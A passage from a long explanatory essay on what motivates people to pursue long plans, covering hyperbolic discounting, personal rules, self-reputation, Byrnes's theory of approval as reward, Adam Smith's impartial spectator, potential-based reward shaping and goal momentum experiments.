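| Exam results | 50 | 17.70 | 10.75 | 7.72 | 86.17 |

Summed over four springs, the exam results are worth more to her now than the trips. Over three, they would be worth less, at 78.45 against 80.13 for the trips. Each future exam result is worth more to her now than the trip it would replace, and because of the curve's long tail, these small advantages eventually add up to more than today's loss. Adding up identical choices would not change an exponential discounter's preference, because the trip would be ahead by the same ratio every year.

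Many economists use a simpler curve, which applies one extra cut to everything that isn't immediate and then discounts exponentially. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie argues that this curve can't adequately explain self-control, and that the high tail of a true hyperbola can motivate people to keep bargains with themselves. But Bénabou and Tirole derive personal rules from a version of the simpler curve, so the hyperbola may not be necessary to explain them.

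Kirby and Guastello tested the effect of linking choices in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. They first found sums for which each participant's preference reversed with delay. For example, a participant might choose the smaller sum today over the larger one in six days, but prefer the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the immediate choice again and truthfully told participants that it would recur in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and that they could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger sum. When the experimenters suggested that today's choice was the best indication of later ones, 46% switched, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the increase. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84% switched.

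The 84% figure supports the claim about adding up rewards. The third of participants who switched without being forced to link their choices are better evidence for personal rules, but the other two-thirds did not switch. Most participants seem to have valued the patient series more highly without treating today's choice as a commitment to it.

### Losing faith in oneself

Those participants may have noticed a gap in Ainslie's argument. Going on the trip this year doesn't cause the student to go next year. If going is merely evidence about what sort of person she is, skipping the trip would give her better evidence without changing the sort of person she is. Yet people do choose actions for what they indicate about themselves. In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, participants kept a hand in very cold water for longer if they had been told that tolerating it was a sign of a healthy heart,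 and for less time if told the opposite.

Bénabou and Tirole fill the gap by assuming that people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't later remember exactly how a temptation felt, but can more reliably remember what they did. A lapse can then affect future behaviour by changing what the person believes about herself, even if her willpower stays the same.

In their model, a person faces the same two decisions in each of two periods, which could be two Fridays. She first decides whether to go out or try to study. If she tries, cravings begin later in the evening and she has to decide whether to persevere. A weak-willed person perseveres on the first Friday if

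c/β − (B − b) ≤ d·m·(V₁ − V₀)

The difficulty of persevering is c, but at the time it feels like c/β, which is larger because β is below 1. B is the benefit of finishing, and b is the benefit of giving up halfway. On the right, m is the chance that she will remember a lapse next week. V₁ is what next Friday is worth to her if she doesn't remember one, V₀ is what it is worth if she does, and d discounts for the week's wait.

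In an example with invented numbers, finishing is worth 9, giving up halfway 3 and going out 2. The effort of persevering subtracts 3, but to a weak-willed student it feels like 6.5 at the time. Finishing brings only 6 more than giving up, so if there were only one evening, she would give up. Next Friday, going out will feel like 4 when she is deciding whether to try. Trying is worth 6 to a strong-willed person (9 minus 3 for the effort) and 3 to a weak-willed one, so she will try only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she is strong-willed.

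If she gives up now and remembers it next week, she will decide that she is weak and go straight out, getting 2 instead of 3. Persevering now gets her only 0.5 less than giving up. Ignoring the discount for the wait, she will therefore persevere if she has at least a 50% chance of remembering a lapse and began with enough confidence in herself. She resists now so that she will at least try next Friday, although she will give up halfway through because it is the last Friday in the model.

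In the model, keeping a diary or having a clear rule might help because both make a lapse harder to forget or excuse. "I never go out on Fridays in term" is easier to check than "I don't go out too often", which allows exceptions such as a friend's birthday.

It also disagrees with Strotz, who credits parental teaching with making people consistent. It argues that a child whose strict parents force her to study learns nothing about her own willpower, and may not trust herself enough to try when they are gone. Both claims could be true if teaching a child to plan differs from forcing her to work, but neither paper tests them on children.

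Rules can also be too strict. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone with little faith in herself may treat every small indulgence as a test and become a miser or a workaholic. They cite an experiment by Kivetz and Simonson in which about a quarter of participants chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over a cash prize worth at least as much. These participants explained that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. Similarly, a medical student might need to book a holiday in advance to make sure she takes one.

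Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation enforces personal rules. Kirby and Guastello's experiment shows that linking choices can matter, but it doesn't show that anyone feared losing faith in themselves.

### Precommitment without foresight

These accounts assume that people think about their future choices. Kurth-Nelson and Redish asked whether an agent that learns only by temporal-difference methods could also restrict its own options. Their agent first chooses between two routes. One leads to a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, while the other leads only to the larger reward.

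In one of their examples, an agent can choose between $100 immediately and $150 a day later, but six days earlier it can take a route that leads only to the $150. With k = 1 per day, the $150 is worth only $75 at the time of the choice, so the agent would take the $100. Six days earlier, the $100 is worth about $14 and the $150 about $19, so the agent should take the route that leads only to the $150.

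Three of the four learning models they examined could not precommit. In the standard version, discounting starts afresh at every step, so an agent that prefers the small reward at the point of choice also prefers it six days earlier. The fourth model, which they had introduced in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, did precommit. Like the network that Fedus and colleagues later built, it approximates hyperbolic discounting by averaging many learners that each discount exponentially. The agent's values can stay fixed while it ranks the rewards one way from the earlier situation and the other way from the later one.

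A reply in *Discounting of reward sequences* reports simulations in which one of the failed models can also precommit, after a minor adjustment that makes it count only the reward remaining in a trial. The simulations are unpublished, but they make it harder to infer from precommitment that the brain contains many parallel discounters.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also found that precommitment depends heavily on the tail of the discount curve. They compared two people whose choices fitted almost the same hyperbola. Using each person's actual curve, they predicted that one would favour precommitment in the $100 and $150 example and the other would avoid it. A single k for each student would therefore be a poor predictor of who will lock her phone in a drawer.

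This kind of learning needs repetition, and Friday night comes every week. After enough lost evenings, a student could learn to go straight from her last lecture to the library without working out why it helps.

### When the shape of the curve matters

For some practical purposes, the difference between the two curves may not matter much. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, simulated people who discount hyperbolically and sometimes settle for a nearby distraction instead of a better goal. A program could nudge them to be more patient, but each nudge carried a penalty, so the program needed a model of how the person discounted to decide when to nudge.

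The program did better when it modelled the person as an exponential discounter with a fixed factor of 1/(1 + k) per step, even though the simulated people did not discount this way. The program had to learn where each action led, and the hyperbolic model was more sensitive to errors in what it had learned. The hyperbolic model predicted the simulated people's values more accurately, but the program using it more often failed to nudge them when they needed it. When the program knew the layout in advance, the hyperbolic model performed as well as a model with perfect information.

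Moore and colleagues used small worlds of 8 to 20 situations, and the fixed factor performed worse when the goal was further away. Over a career, the fixed factor would fail, because at k = 0.01 per day it discounts almost exactly as steeply as Strotz's consistent planner. Their study left out preference reversals and precommitment, so its result isn't evidence against personal rules.

### Intentions that stay settled

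Ainslie, and Bénabou and Tirole, assume that the student compares the party with her studies on Friday night and that a rule gives her another reason to study. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that she often doesn't need to make the comparison. In his view, an intention settles a question, so once she has decided to study on Fridays, she stops asking whether to do it and starts asking which chapters to read. People have good reason not to reopen a question without cause, because they can't deliberate about everything afresh and their other plans depend on earlier decisions.

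The philosopher Richard Holton applies this idea to temptation. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires one expects to have later, and weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. Philosophers have more often defined weakness of will as acting against one's better judgement. But on the day of the trip, the student may sincerely judge that going is better, as the hyperbolic curve predicts. Holton would still call her weak-willed if she went, even though she would be following her judgement at the time.

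Neither philosopher thinks people need a new reward at each step to persist with a plan. Temporally extended actions in reinforcement learning are similar, since an agent that has chosen "finish medical school" doesn't compare it with parties along the way. But the engineer decides when the agent may reconsider, while a human student can do so whenever she likes.

### What keeps the question closed

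The difficulty comes when a friend calls at eight on Friday evening to ask if she is coming to the party. Her resolution may have kept her from thinking about it all afternoon, but now she has to. To stay in, she needs a motive for refusing to reconsider, or for sticking to her decision if she does reconsider.

Holton argues that people keep their resolutions by using willpower, which he compares to a muscle that takes effort to use and can tire. Ainslie thinks self-control needs no separate faculty of will. Even if people have one, using it is unpleasant, and something must still make the effort seem worthwhile.

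Under both Ainslie's rules and Bénabou and Tirole's model, the student can have a motive to study on a Friday without getting a reward that evening. She sees that going out would make her less likely to study on later Fridays, and she cares about those Fridays. That would satisfy Byrnes's looser condition, which allows an act to be a means to an end the person has in mind. But rules only protect an aim she already values, so they can't explain why she wanted to be a doctor.

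Fear of failing oneself could also mean something closer to Byrnes's own answer. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the student wants to think of herself as strong-willed only because that belief will help her try again. They mention related work by Bodner and Prelec in which a person may simply enjoy thinking well of himself. If the student feels proud as she declines the invitation, or would feel ashamed of accepting it, she gets a reward or punishment that night. Byrnes would trace those feelings to imagined approval.

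The two motives should lead to different behavior at the last temptation. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a weak-willed person always gives in on the final occasion, because she has no later efforts to protect. Someone moved by pride has as much reason to hold out then as before. Medical training is a poor test of the difference, since even the last exam affects what comes after it. A better test would be a runner on her last training run before she gives up the sport for good. If she finishes the final mile with nobody watching, pride or habit could explain it, but a wish to protect her future self-control could not.

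## Approval and pride as payment for each step

Byrnes thinks the brain rewards people for what others think of them, or would think, as they imagine it, probably thousands of times a day. Even a runner who finishes her last mile with nobody watching may be imagining an audience. If Byrnes is right, the medical student gets a small reward whenever she goes to the library and pictures people she admires thinking well of her, so she doesn't have to wait fifteen years for one.

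### How a brain could reward being liked

Genes would have to set up such a reward before a child knows anyone. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that issues rewards. The second part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inherited wiring that can respond to pain or food. But what the student knows about Zoe, the acquaintance in Byrnes's examples, is stored in the learning part, in a form that no gene could anticipate. The problem is how inherited wiring could pick out the pattern that means "Zoe is impressed with me".

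Byrnes's answer starts with circuits in the brainstem that crudely detect other people from their faces, voices and the way they walk. These circuits switch on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Other circuits learn what tends to accompany this signal, so that later just thinking of Zoe can switch it on.

When that happens, Byrnes supposes, the student's brain stops using input from her body for a fraction of a second. Her sense of being tense or pleased normally has to match that input. Without it, her sense settles on whatever feeling fits what she is thinking about, which is Zoe. If Zoe is smiling, that feeling is pleasure. The inherited part can already detect the student's own pleasure, and because the signal for another person is on, it registers this pleasure as Zoe's.

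The reward then depends on whether Zoe seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake, which the student's level of physical arousal tracks. As a rough formula,

reward = side × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

where side is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Say that a neighbour and a professor are both pleased by 2 units, and that the student's arousal is 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the professor. She gets a reward of 2 from the neighbour and 6 from the professor. If she thought of the professor as an enemy, his pleasure would be worth −6 to her. Byrnes gives no equation, and he thinks the real relationship is more complicated, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

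This explains why the student would want Zoe to be happy, but not why she would want Zoe to think well of her. Byrnes argues that one circuit produces both wishes. It reacts most strongly when someone turns to face us, makes eye contact or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is thinking about us, so we learn to care especially about what people feel while they have us in mind. In *Social drives 1* (November 2025), Byrnes calls the rewards from these moments Approval Reward, and uses Sympathy Reward for those that come when a friend is happy about something else.

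Byrnes now thinks how much we want someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them, not on how much we admire them, as he used to think. His nine-year-old son constantly tries to impress his parents, but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. If Byrnes is right, a formidable professor's approval should do more to keep the student working than an adoring younger cousin's.

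Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is confident about the inherited detectors and the learned associations, and fairly confident about the brief switch of attention, but he calls the circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can't say which cells make it up. He guesses that a group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus produces the signal that marks another person, and that the friend-or-enemy setting is probably somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its connections lead.

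Animal studies are inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly with it. Byrnes accepts that this behavior doesn't require his circuit, because rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

### Approval from people who are not there

Approval can explain long plans only if it motivates the student when she is alone in the library. She can picture her aunt being proud of her, but it isn't obvious why this would stay pleasant. If the picture only made her expect praise, and no praise came, the prediction error would be negative each time. She would soon learn that the picture doesn't lead to praise, and it would stop being pleasant.

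Byrnes answers with the example of a spider behind the sofa. Inherited circuits can detect a large spider in view, but not a hidden one. If the brain punished people only for spiders they could see, they could feel better by closing their eyes, and they would eventually learn not to worry about hidden spiders. He thinks the brain avoids this by generalising before it issues the punishment. A thought that resembles seeing a spider sets off the real punishment, so experience never teaches people to ignore hidden spiders.

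Imagined approval would work the same way, as a reward in its own right, though Byrnes thinks it is much weaker than approval from someone in the room. In his example, an important person says something confusing, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. The reward comes when you realise this, even though nobody is there to express approval.

### Pride in saving for a car

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* applies this to someone saving for a car she will buy in three months. Byrnes agrees that going without things is unpleasant, but he thinks her pride in saving usually outweighs this. She is probably telling her friends about the plan and how it's going, or at least imagining telling them. He therefore thinks saving is already pleasant on balance, so she isn't suffering now for a benefit later.

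Pride could also keep the medical student home from the spring trip. On the day, the trip was worth 60 to her and the exam result only 50, so she will stay if revising also brings her more than 10 units of pride. She doesn't need a personal rule or a gentler discount curve, and her choice doesn't depend on what she expects to do next spring.

But approval also gives her a reason to go. The friends who want her on the trip are standing in her doorway, while she is only imagining her aunt's approval, which may be much weaker. For Approval Reward to explain why she stays, she must care much more about the people who would admire her for studying than about the friends who want her to come.

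Byrnes also uses approval to explain why studying can feel like what the student really wants and the trip like a temptation. People often dislike homework but wish they liked it. He thinks the desires we endorse are mostly those that would impress our friends and idols if they could read our minds. If the student's family admired adventure and thought exams were petty, she might see studying as the bad habit.

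Approval is a less dependable support for a fifteen-year plan than it first seems. A person who wants to cure cancer for its own sake has a reason to keep wanting it, since she is less likely to succeed if she stops. Byrnes points out that the desire for approval creates little or no pressure to keep a goal. We are generally happy to change goals if the people we admire would be impressed by the change. A student who befriends a group of musicians could therefore drop medicine without learning anything new about it. Medical schools may reduce that risk by surrounding students with other people who want to be doctors.

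Byrnes's evidence that approval is nearly always involved is that people become suspicious when they can't see where it would come from. His example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. He says most people who hear of it assume the person really wants the perks and status. Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, and he thinks this is because a community now admires it.

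Neither observation is strong evidence. People's suspicions about other people's motives could be wrong. A community that admires earning to give also tells newcomers that the option exists and how to do it, which would make it more common even if nobody cared about being admired.

### From wanting approval to wanting a career

Byrnes's rule was that an act we want to do either regularly comes just before a reward or serves a goal we are consciously thinking about. He bases this on his view of how reinforcement learning and credit assignment work in the brain. He then argues that people trying to impress others are rarely thinking about the long-term benefits of a good reputation. The rule therefore implies that being admired is rewarding in itself.

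That is a reasonable argument about wanting to be admired, if the rule is right. But it doesn't show that the student needs approval when she enrols in chemistry, because she does have an end in mind. Byrnes can also accept that reward shaped her goal, since he counts all human motivation as reinforcement learning in a broad sense.

His own account of desire suggests how she could come to want a career she has never had. In *Social drives 1*, a desire is a concept that was active in the mind just before a reward, so that it now seems good as an end in itself. One of his examples is world peace, which nobody has experienced. Likewise, the student only needs to have thought about being a doctor. Suppose that at ten she told her grandmother she was going to be a doctor, and her grandmother beamed. The idea of being a doctor came just before a reward. After enough conversations like that, the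 idea might be attractive enough for her to start planning.

This is a better answer to Byrnes's original challenge than the one he gives. It explains why an 18-year-old would value a job she has never done, even if she feels no pride on the day she fills in the form. Approval could create the goal without rewarding every step towards it. But if desires fade when they stop predicting reward, as Byrnes thinks, the approval would probably have to continue in some form. He says someone who finds an activity miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten times.

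### Adam Smith's prudent man

A reader of Byrnes's essay recommended Adam Smith, who asked almost the same question in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that a pleasure ten years away interests us so little, compared with one we could have today, that the later pleasure could never outweigh the earlier one on its own. He thought we keep going because we know that we deserve other people's esteem if we persevere and their contempt if we don't.

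In a part he added in 1790, Smith described the prudent man, who keeps giving up ease now for greater and more lasting ease later. According to Smith, the approval of the *impartial spectator* supports and rewards him while he does this. The spectator, whom Smith also called "the man within the breast", is an imagined onlooker who understands our situation but has no stake in it.

Smith's spectator doesn't feel our present appetites, so a pleasure next year matters as much to him as one today. If the student judges the spring trip as he would, the exam result is worth 100 and the trip 60, even on the morning the bus leaves. Imagining him therefore corrects for the steep discount curve as well as adding a reward. Imagining Byrnes's friends and idols may not correct for it, and imagining her friends might only make the student more eager to go on the trip.

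Smith also thought that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that undeserved praise pleases only the vain. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that the reward system responds to what is in a person's mind. If a student copies her answers, her friends may admire her mark, but she knows she copied, and they wouldn't admire her if they knew it too.

The inner spectator may not be impartial. One of Byrnes's readers reported deliberately replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character. The reader then began to feel pride in acting out of self-interest, which had almost never made them proud before. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that the standard people use to approve of themselves can change a lot.

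### Why pride might have evolved

Byrnes thinks evolution made approval rewarding because people don't plan well enough to seek it exactly when it is useful. A perfect planner would do so without needing pride. He compares this reward to pain. People who can't feel pain, because of leprosy or a congenital condition, are often very careless about injuries even when they know the consequences. In a small band of hunter-gatherers, a bad reputation could be as dangerous as a wound. People who liked you would want you to stay and would be more willing to go along with your plans.

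Another reader suggested that caring about approval might instead be a sensible policy for an uncertain world. For example, you might tip a waiter you don't expect to see again because he could save you from a mugger that evening. Byrnes replied that people abandon such policies when they understand the reasons for them, just as he now sometimes goes out in the snow without boots. But he said they keep caring about admiration even when they know nothing will come of it. He also thinks this concern appears too early in life and too reliably for each person to have worked it out. He offers these as everyday observations, and they don't rule out a large role for learning.

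Evolutionary psychologists have proposed that pride helps a person decide how much effort an achievement deserves. On this theory, the intensity of her pride is an estimate of how much more others will value her for the achievement. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, with participants from countries on several continents. Some rated how highly they would regard someone with a particular trait or achievement, while others rated how proud they would be if it were their own.

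The more highly one group regarded something, the prouder the other group expected to be of it. The correlation was strong within countries, and people's pride also tracked the judgements of audiences abroad. In a later study of small-scale societies, pride again tracked local opinion, though it matched the opinions of other communities less closely.

Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the match can't have come from raters trying to be consistent. But the match doesn't prove that pride is a forecast of other people's opinions. People who grow up together tend to agree about what is worth doing, and someone who had absorbed those standards would give the same answers without estimating what anyone else thinks.

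Even if pride is a forecast of admiration, it may do little to motivate the individual steps of a long plan. The student can expect a lot of admiration for being a doctor but almost none for reading chapter four of her chemistry textbook. For pride to motivate her to read the chapter, she has to think of the reading as part of becoming a doctor. Telling friends how the plan is going could help, because they can then admire a dull week's work as progress.

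### Can approval explain everything?

Some readers thought Byrnes's idea explained too much. One objected that if approval can explain saving for a car, it can be stretched to cover many actions that other drives explain better. The same reader couldn't see what the theory predicted that a rival theory would not. Another replied that approval obviously motivates us, and that the relevant question is how much and how often. That is the right question, but Byrnes has no measurements to support his answer, "almost always".

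Imagined approval makes the problem worse. If the student says she was thinking only about chemistry, Byrnes can reply that she pictured her aunt too briefly to notice. He does think shifts of attention lasting a fraction of a second are hard to detect, both at the time and afterwards. He may be right, but if he is, the student's account of her motives can't be evidence against his theory.

Commenting on *Social drives 1*, a reader proposed several experiments, including one that would vary how many audience members looked at a speaker and test whether stage fright increased. Byrnes said he was "acutely aware of the risk of post-hoc storytelling", but he doubted that such experiments would settle much. If people with more stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more, he could say that eye contact had frightened them, and if they looked less, he could say they were avoiding it.

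He acknowledges that his theory can accommodate either result, so neither would support it. He does expect a speaker's arousal to jump at the moment of eye contact, and to jump more in people with stage fright. If it didn't, he would be mildly surprised but probably wouldn't change his mind about anything important. He has more faith in tracing the neurons as a test.

Byrnes also explained that an experiment is most useful when there are two plausible hypotheses to compare, and that he usually struggles to find even one. Long plans are an easier case because several explanations already exist. For example, an experimenter could add or remove an audience while keeping the goal and the work the same.

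### Reward or value?

The reader who mentioned their ageing parents' exercise made a more precise objection. This reader agreed that saving for a car feels good straight away, but thought the feeling came from the saver's value function. On this view, the saver feels good because she judges that things are going well, whether or not anyone approves.

The prediction error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next moment, minus the value of this one. Suppose that the saver makes twelve weekly deposits, that each reduces her enjoyment by 2 units, that the car will be worth 100, and, for simplicity, that γ = 1. Before she thinks of the plan, her situation is worth 0. Once she adopts it, her situation is worth 100 − 24 = 76, so she gets a prediction error of 76 without any reward. After the first deposit, eleven remain and her situation is worth 100 − 22 = 78, so the prediction error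 for that week is −2 + 78 − 76 = 0. It will be zero every week as long as everything goes to plan.

Now suppose each deposit also brings 3 units of approval, so the reward for the week is +1 instead of −2. The plan is worth 112 when she adopts it and 111 after the first deposit. The prediction error is 1 + 111 − 112, which is again zero, because she expected the approval.

The two savers differ in the reward they have received. If a thief takes the money just after the last deposit, the saver without approval has lost 24 units of enjoyment and received nothing in return. The saver with approval is 12 units ahead, because approval was a reward received every week. Adopting the plan raised both savers' values once, but value is only a forecast of reward, and this forecast depended on a car that neither of them got.

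Byrnes can't support his theory just by pointing out that saving feels pleasant, because the two savers should feel the same about a routine deposit. Neither should enjoy it if pleasure follows prediction error, and both should if pleasure follows value. A better test is whether a saver keeps saving after she stops wanting the car. She should stop if value alone was motivating her, but she might well continue if she was proud of being thrifty.

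Byrnes didn't dispute the reader's distinction, and in the same exchange he agreed that other innate drives can support plans too, as hunger does for the man on his embarrassing drive. In another comment, Byrnes marvels that people who enjoyed a restaurant once can go back a month later using a complicated plan, with bus timetables and a detour around roadworks, that will almost certainly work the first time.

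These are large concessions, because if one good dinner can motivate a plan a month later, the brain doesn't need a social reward for the first step of every plan. Byrnes could still be right that approval is usually present, or that the value of a distant career is too weak to motivate people without it. But these claims depend on how often people need approval and how much of it they need, which his theory of the circuit doesn't establish.

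Byrnes also told a reader that he was mostly describing the median person. He excludes people who are unusually good at pursuing goals, a group he says includes most successful scientists and company founders, and he doubts that humans would have invented science if everyone spent all their time seeking approval. Yet the people he excludes probably account for a large share of the world's most ambitious long-term plans. Medicine is a convenient example for him because so many families are delighted to have a doctor. He would find it harder to explain a student who spent fifteen years on a theory that everyone she knew thought was a waste of time.

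## Progress, enjoyment and anticipation as payment for each step

Someone who spends fifteen years on a theory that everyone around her dismisses gets very little approval, but she may enjoy the problems, feel that she is making progress, or look forward to being proved right. If such rewards are common, Byrnes could be right that people get a reward for each step of a long plan but wrong that the reward is nearly always approval.

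### Moving the reward forward

Engineers often use *reward shaping*, which means giving a learning program extra rewards to guide it towards a distant one. This can go badly wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example of the problem. The bicycle gets a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction makes the reward 2 for a move forward and −1 for a move back. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of 1 each time, and without discounting the bicycle gets more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

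Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every situation a number called its potential, Φ, and pays the learner for changes in it:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

A move back now loses the bonus that the move forward earned. More generally, when a learner adds up its discounted bonuses along any route, the potentials in the middle cancel. If the end has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same for every route from that start. The bonuses therefore can't change how the routes rank or which course of action is best.

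The five-stage medical career shows what this does to a long plan. It had a single reward of 100 in the last stage and a discount factor of 0.9 per stage. Suppose that the five stages have potentials of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80:

| Step | Original reward | Bonus | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science to first degree | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| First degree to medical school | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Medical school to hospital training | 0 | 14 | 14 |
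| Hospital training to practice | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Practice | 100 | −80 | 20 |

Both columns of rewards are worth 65.6 to the student at the start, but with the bonuses she gets a reward at every stage. If she drops out of medical school for a life with a potential of zero, she loses 40. Discounted to the start, that loss is 32.4, the same as her first two bonuses combined.

The pride a student gains by announcing a plan may not be offset by an equal loss when she abandons it. If friends admire her for announcing that she will be a doctor and think no less of her when she quits, she can win their admiration again next year by announcing that she will be a lawyer. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, any change to the rewards in which such gains and losses don't cancel can make the wrong behaviour optimal unless the designer knows more about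 the task.

Klassen points out that the ideal potential for a situation is its true value. The new reward is then r + γV(next) − V(now), which is the prediction error from temporal-difference learning. It is zero for every correct step and negative for every mistake. A perfectly informed designer would therefore give the student no reward for going to lectures and a negative reward for skipping them. Progress feels like a gain only if the potential is cruder than the true value, as in the table.

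It may also be impossible to tell from someone's behaviour whether progress rewards her at all. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. For a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. So a student who gets a small reward for each stage may behave exactly like one who gets no such rewards but whose teachers had already told her how valuable each stage was. Observing how someone saves may therefore not settle the disagreement between Byrnes and the reader who thought that saving feels good because of the saver's value function.

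In practice, safe bonuses don't always help much. Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that these bonuses sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally.

### Why a limited agent needs other rewards

An agent that could plan perfectly would gain nothing from bonuses for intermediate steps. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that agents with limits should often have goals that differ from their designer's, and that how the goals should differ depends on the limit.

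In the first experiment, a simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and a new worm appeared elsewhere whenever it ate one. The designer cared only about how many worms the bird ate. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead, and from some places the worm was eight moves away. From there, a bird that planned four moves ahead found no reward in any sequence of moves it considered, so it moved at random.

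Sorg and colleagues added a bonus reward for doing things the bird had not done recently. If the bird last took an action in a given place c steps ago, the bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is 0 for an action it has just taken and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. They searched for the mixture of this bonus and the reward for eating that led to the most worms. The bonus made the bird search systematically, and at some planning depths a bird with the bonus did at least as well as an ordinary bird that planned two moves further ahead. The bonus made no difference at a depth of zero, because rewards did not affect the bird's choices. It also didn't help at a depth of eight, because the bird could always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm.

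The benefit was larger when the bird couldn't see the worm until reaching it. A bird rewarded only for eating caught fewer than one worm per 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random caught about 60. With the best mixture of rewards for novelty and eating, the bird caught about 745. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked caught about 1,150. Although the designer only wanted the bird to eat, the best mixture gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

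These bonuses don't follow the safe formula, and they change what the agent is trying to do. That can be worth it when the agent is too limited to find the best course of action anyway. Byrnes similarly suggested that evolution made approval rewarding because people plan badly. His argument would apply to any reward that usually leads a short-sighted creature in the right direction, and in these worlds that reward was novelty.

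It also implies that the student needs such rewards most when she plans the fewest steps ahead. At 18, with the stages of a medical career laid out for her, she may look far enough ahead to enrol without them. On a Friday night three years later, she is more like the bird that plans four moves ahead.

### Feedback that matches long-run value

People can learn to look further ahead if feedback arrives at the right moment. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues had online participants choose three-step routes through a map of hidden gains and losses. The first step could bring at most $4 and the last up to $48, and clicking on a location to reveal its gain or loss cost $1. On the first trial, 38% of participants without the tutor looked only at the first step, showing present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate results.

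The tutor used an idea from reward shaping. It compared the long-run value of each click with that of the best click available, and made the participant wait after a mistake. A click worth 3 less than the best one led to a 5-second wait. This is close to the ideal potential, since participants had to wait only after mistakes.

After practice with the tutor, participants earned an average of $36.20 per trial, compared with $24.60 for those who practised alone. About half of the tutored participants eventually looked at the final destinations first and planned from there, compared with a quarter of the others. The training carried over to a five-step task with a different story.

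Because the experimenters controlled who got the tutor, these differences are evidence that the tutor affected how people planned. They are weaker evidence that the well-timed penalties were responsible, because the tutor also highlighted the click that the participant should have made, and in another experiment a video of the best strategy worked just as well as practice with the tutor. The tutor also gave some approval, telling people that they had done a good job when they clicked correctly. But praise from a computer seems a poor explanation for why people kept planning well on a later task that gave no feedback.

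### The pull of a half-finished goal

The tutor's participants learned to look ahead, but people also consider how much they have already done. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O’Doherty, 2025) tested how much this affects the choice between goals. Participants collected cat, hat and car tokens. Seven of a kind made a suit worth 10 points towards a cash bonus, and an unfinished suit earned nothing. Each round, they drew a card for one suit, which might yield a token.

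The odds changed every 30 rounds. In one type of block, one suit yielded a token 80% of the time and the others 20%. Participants kept their tokens when they switched suits, so they could leave a suit and return to it later without losing any.

Suppose someone has five cats and two hats when the odds change in favour of hats. To complete a suit, she needs either two more cats, at a 20% chance per round, or five more hats, at 80%. The cats will take ten rounds on average and the hats just over six, so she should switch. Aenugu and O'Doherty built a program that looked ahead in this way, and in about 40% of rounds it did not choose the suit nearest completion. In those rounds, participants chose the suit nearest completion more often than the program's choice, whatever the odds.

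Participants improved when they were told the type of block, without being told which suit it favoured, but they still leaned towards the advanced suit. They also went back to it after leaving it, so reluctance to switch does not fully explain the bias. Overall, they collected far fewer suits than the program, and in one of the first two experiments they did no better than a rule of always pursuing the most advanced suit.

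Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this by *momentum*. The value of a goal is the fraction already completed, m, multiplied by a learned estimate of the speed of progress, v, plus a general liking for the goal, b:

Q = vm + b

Temporal-difference learning updates the estimates. With γ = 0.95, v = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a suit with three of its seven tokens has a value of 0.314. A fourth token raises the value to 0.386, giving a prediction error of 0.95 × 0.386 − 0.314 = 0.052. A round without a token gives an error of only −0.016. With a 20% chance of a token, the average error is about −0.002, so the goal loses its appeal very slowly even when most attempts fail. A student whose marks have collapsed might carry on for months in the same way.

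The momentum model beat several rivals, including a planner that learned the odds badly, a planner that discounted hyperbolically, and a model that combined looking ahead with looking back. All the main rivals included a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so habit alone doesn't explain the result. In the first experiment, the momentum model described 72% of participants better than a model that learned which suit was yielding tokens and stuck with it. When participants knew the type of block, the share fell to 58%, and participants better described by the other model earned more.

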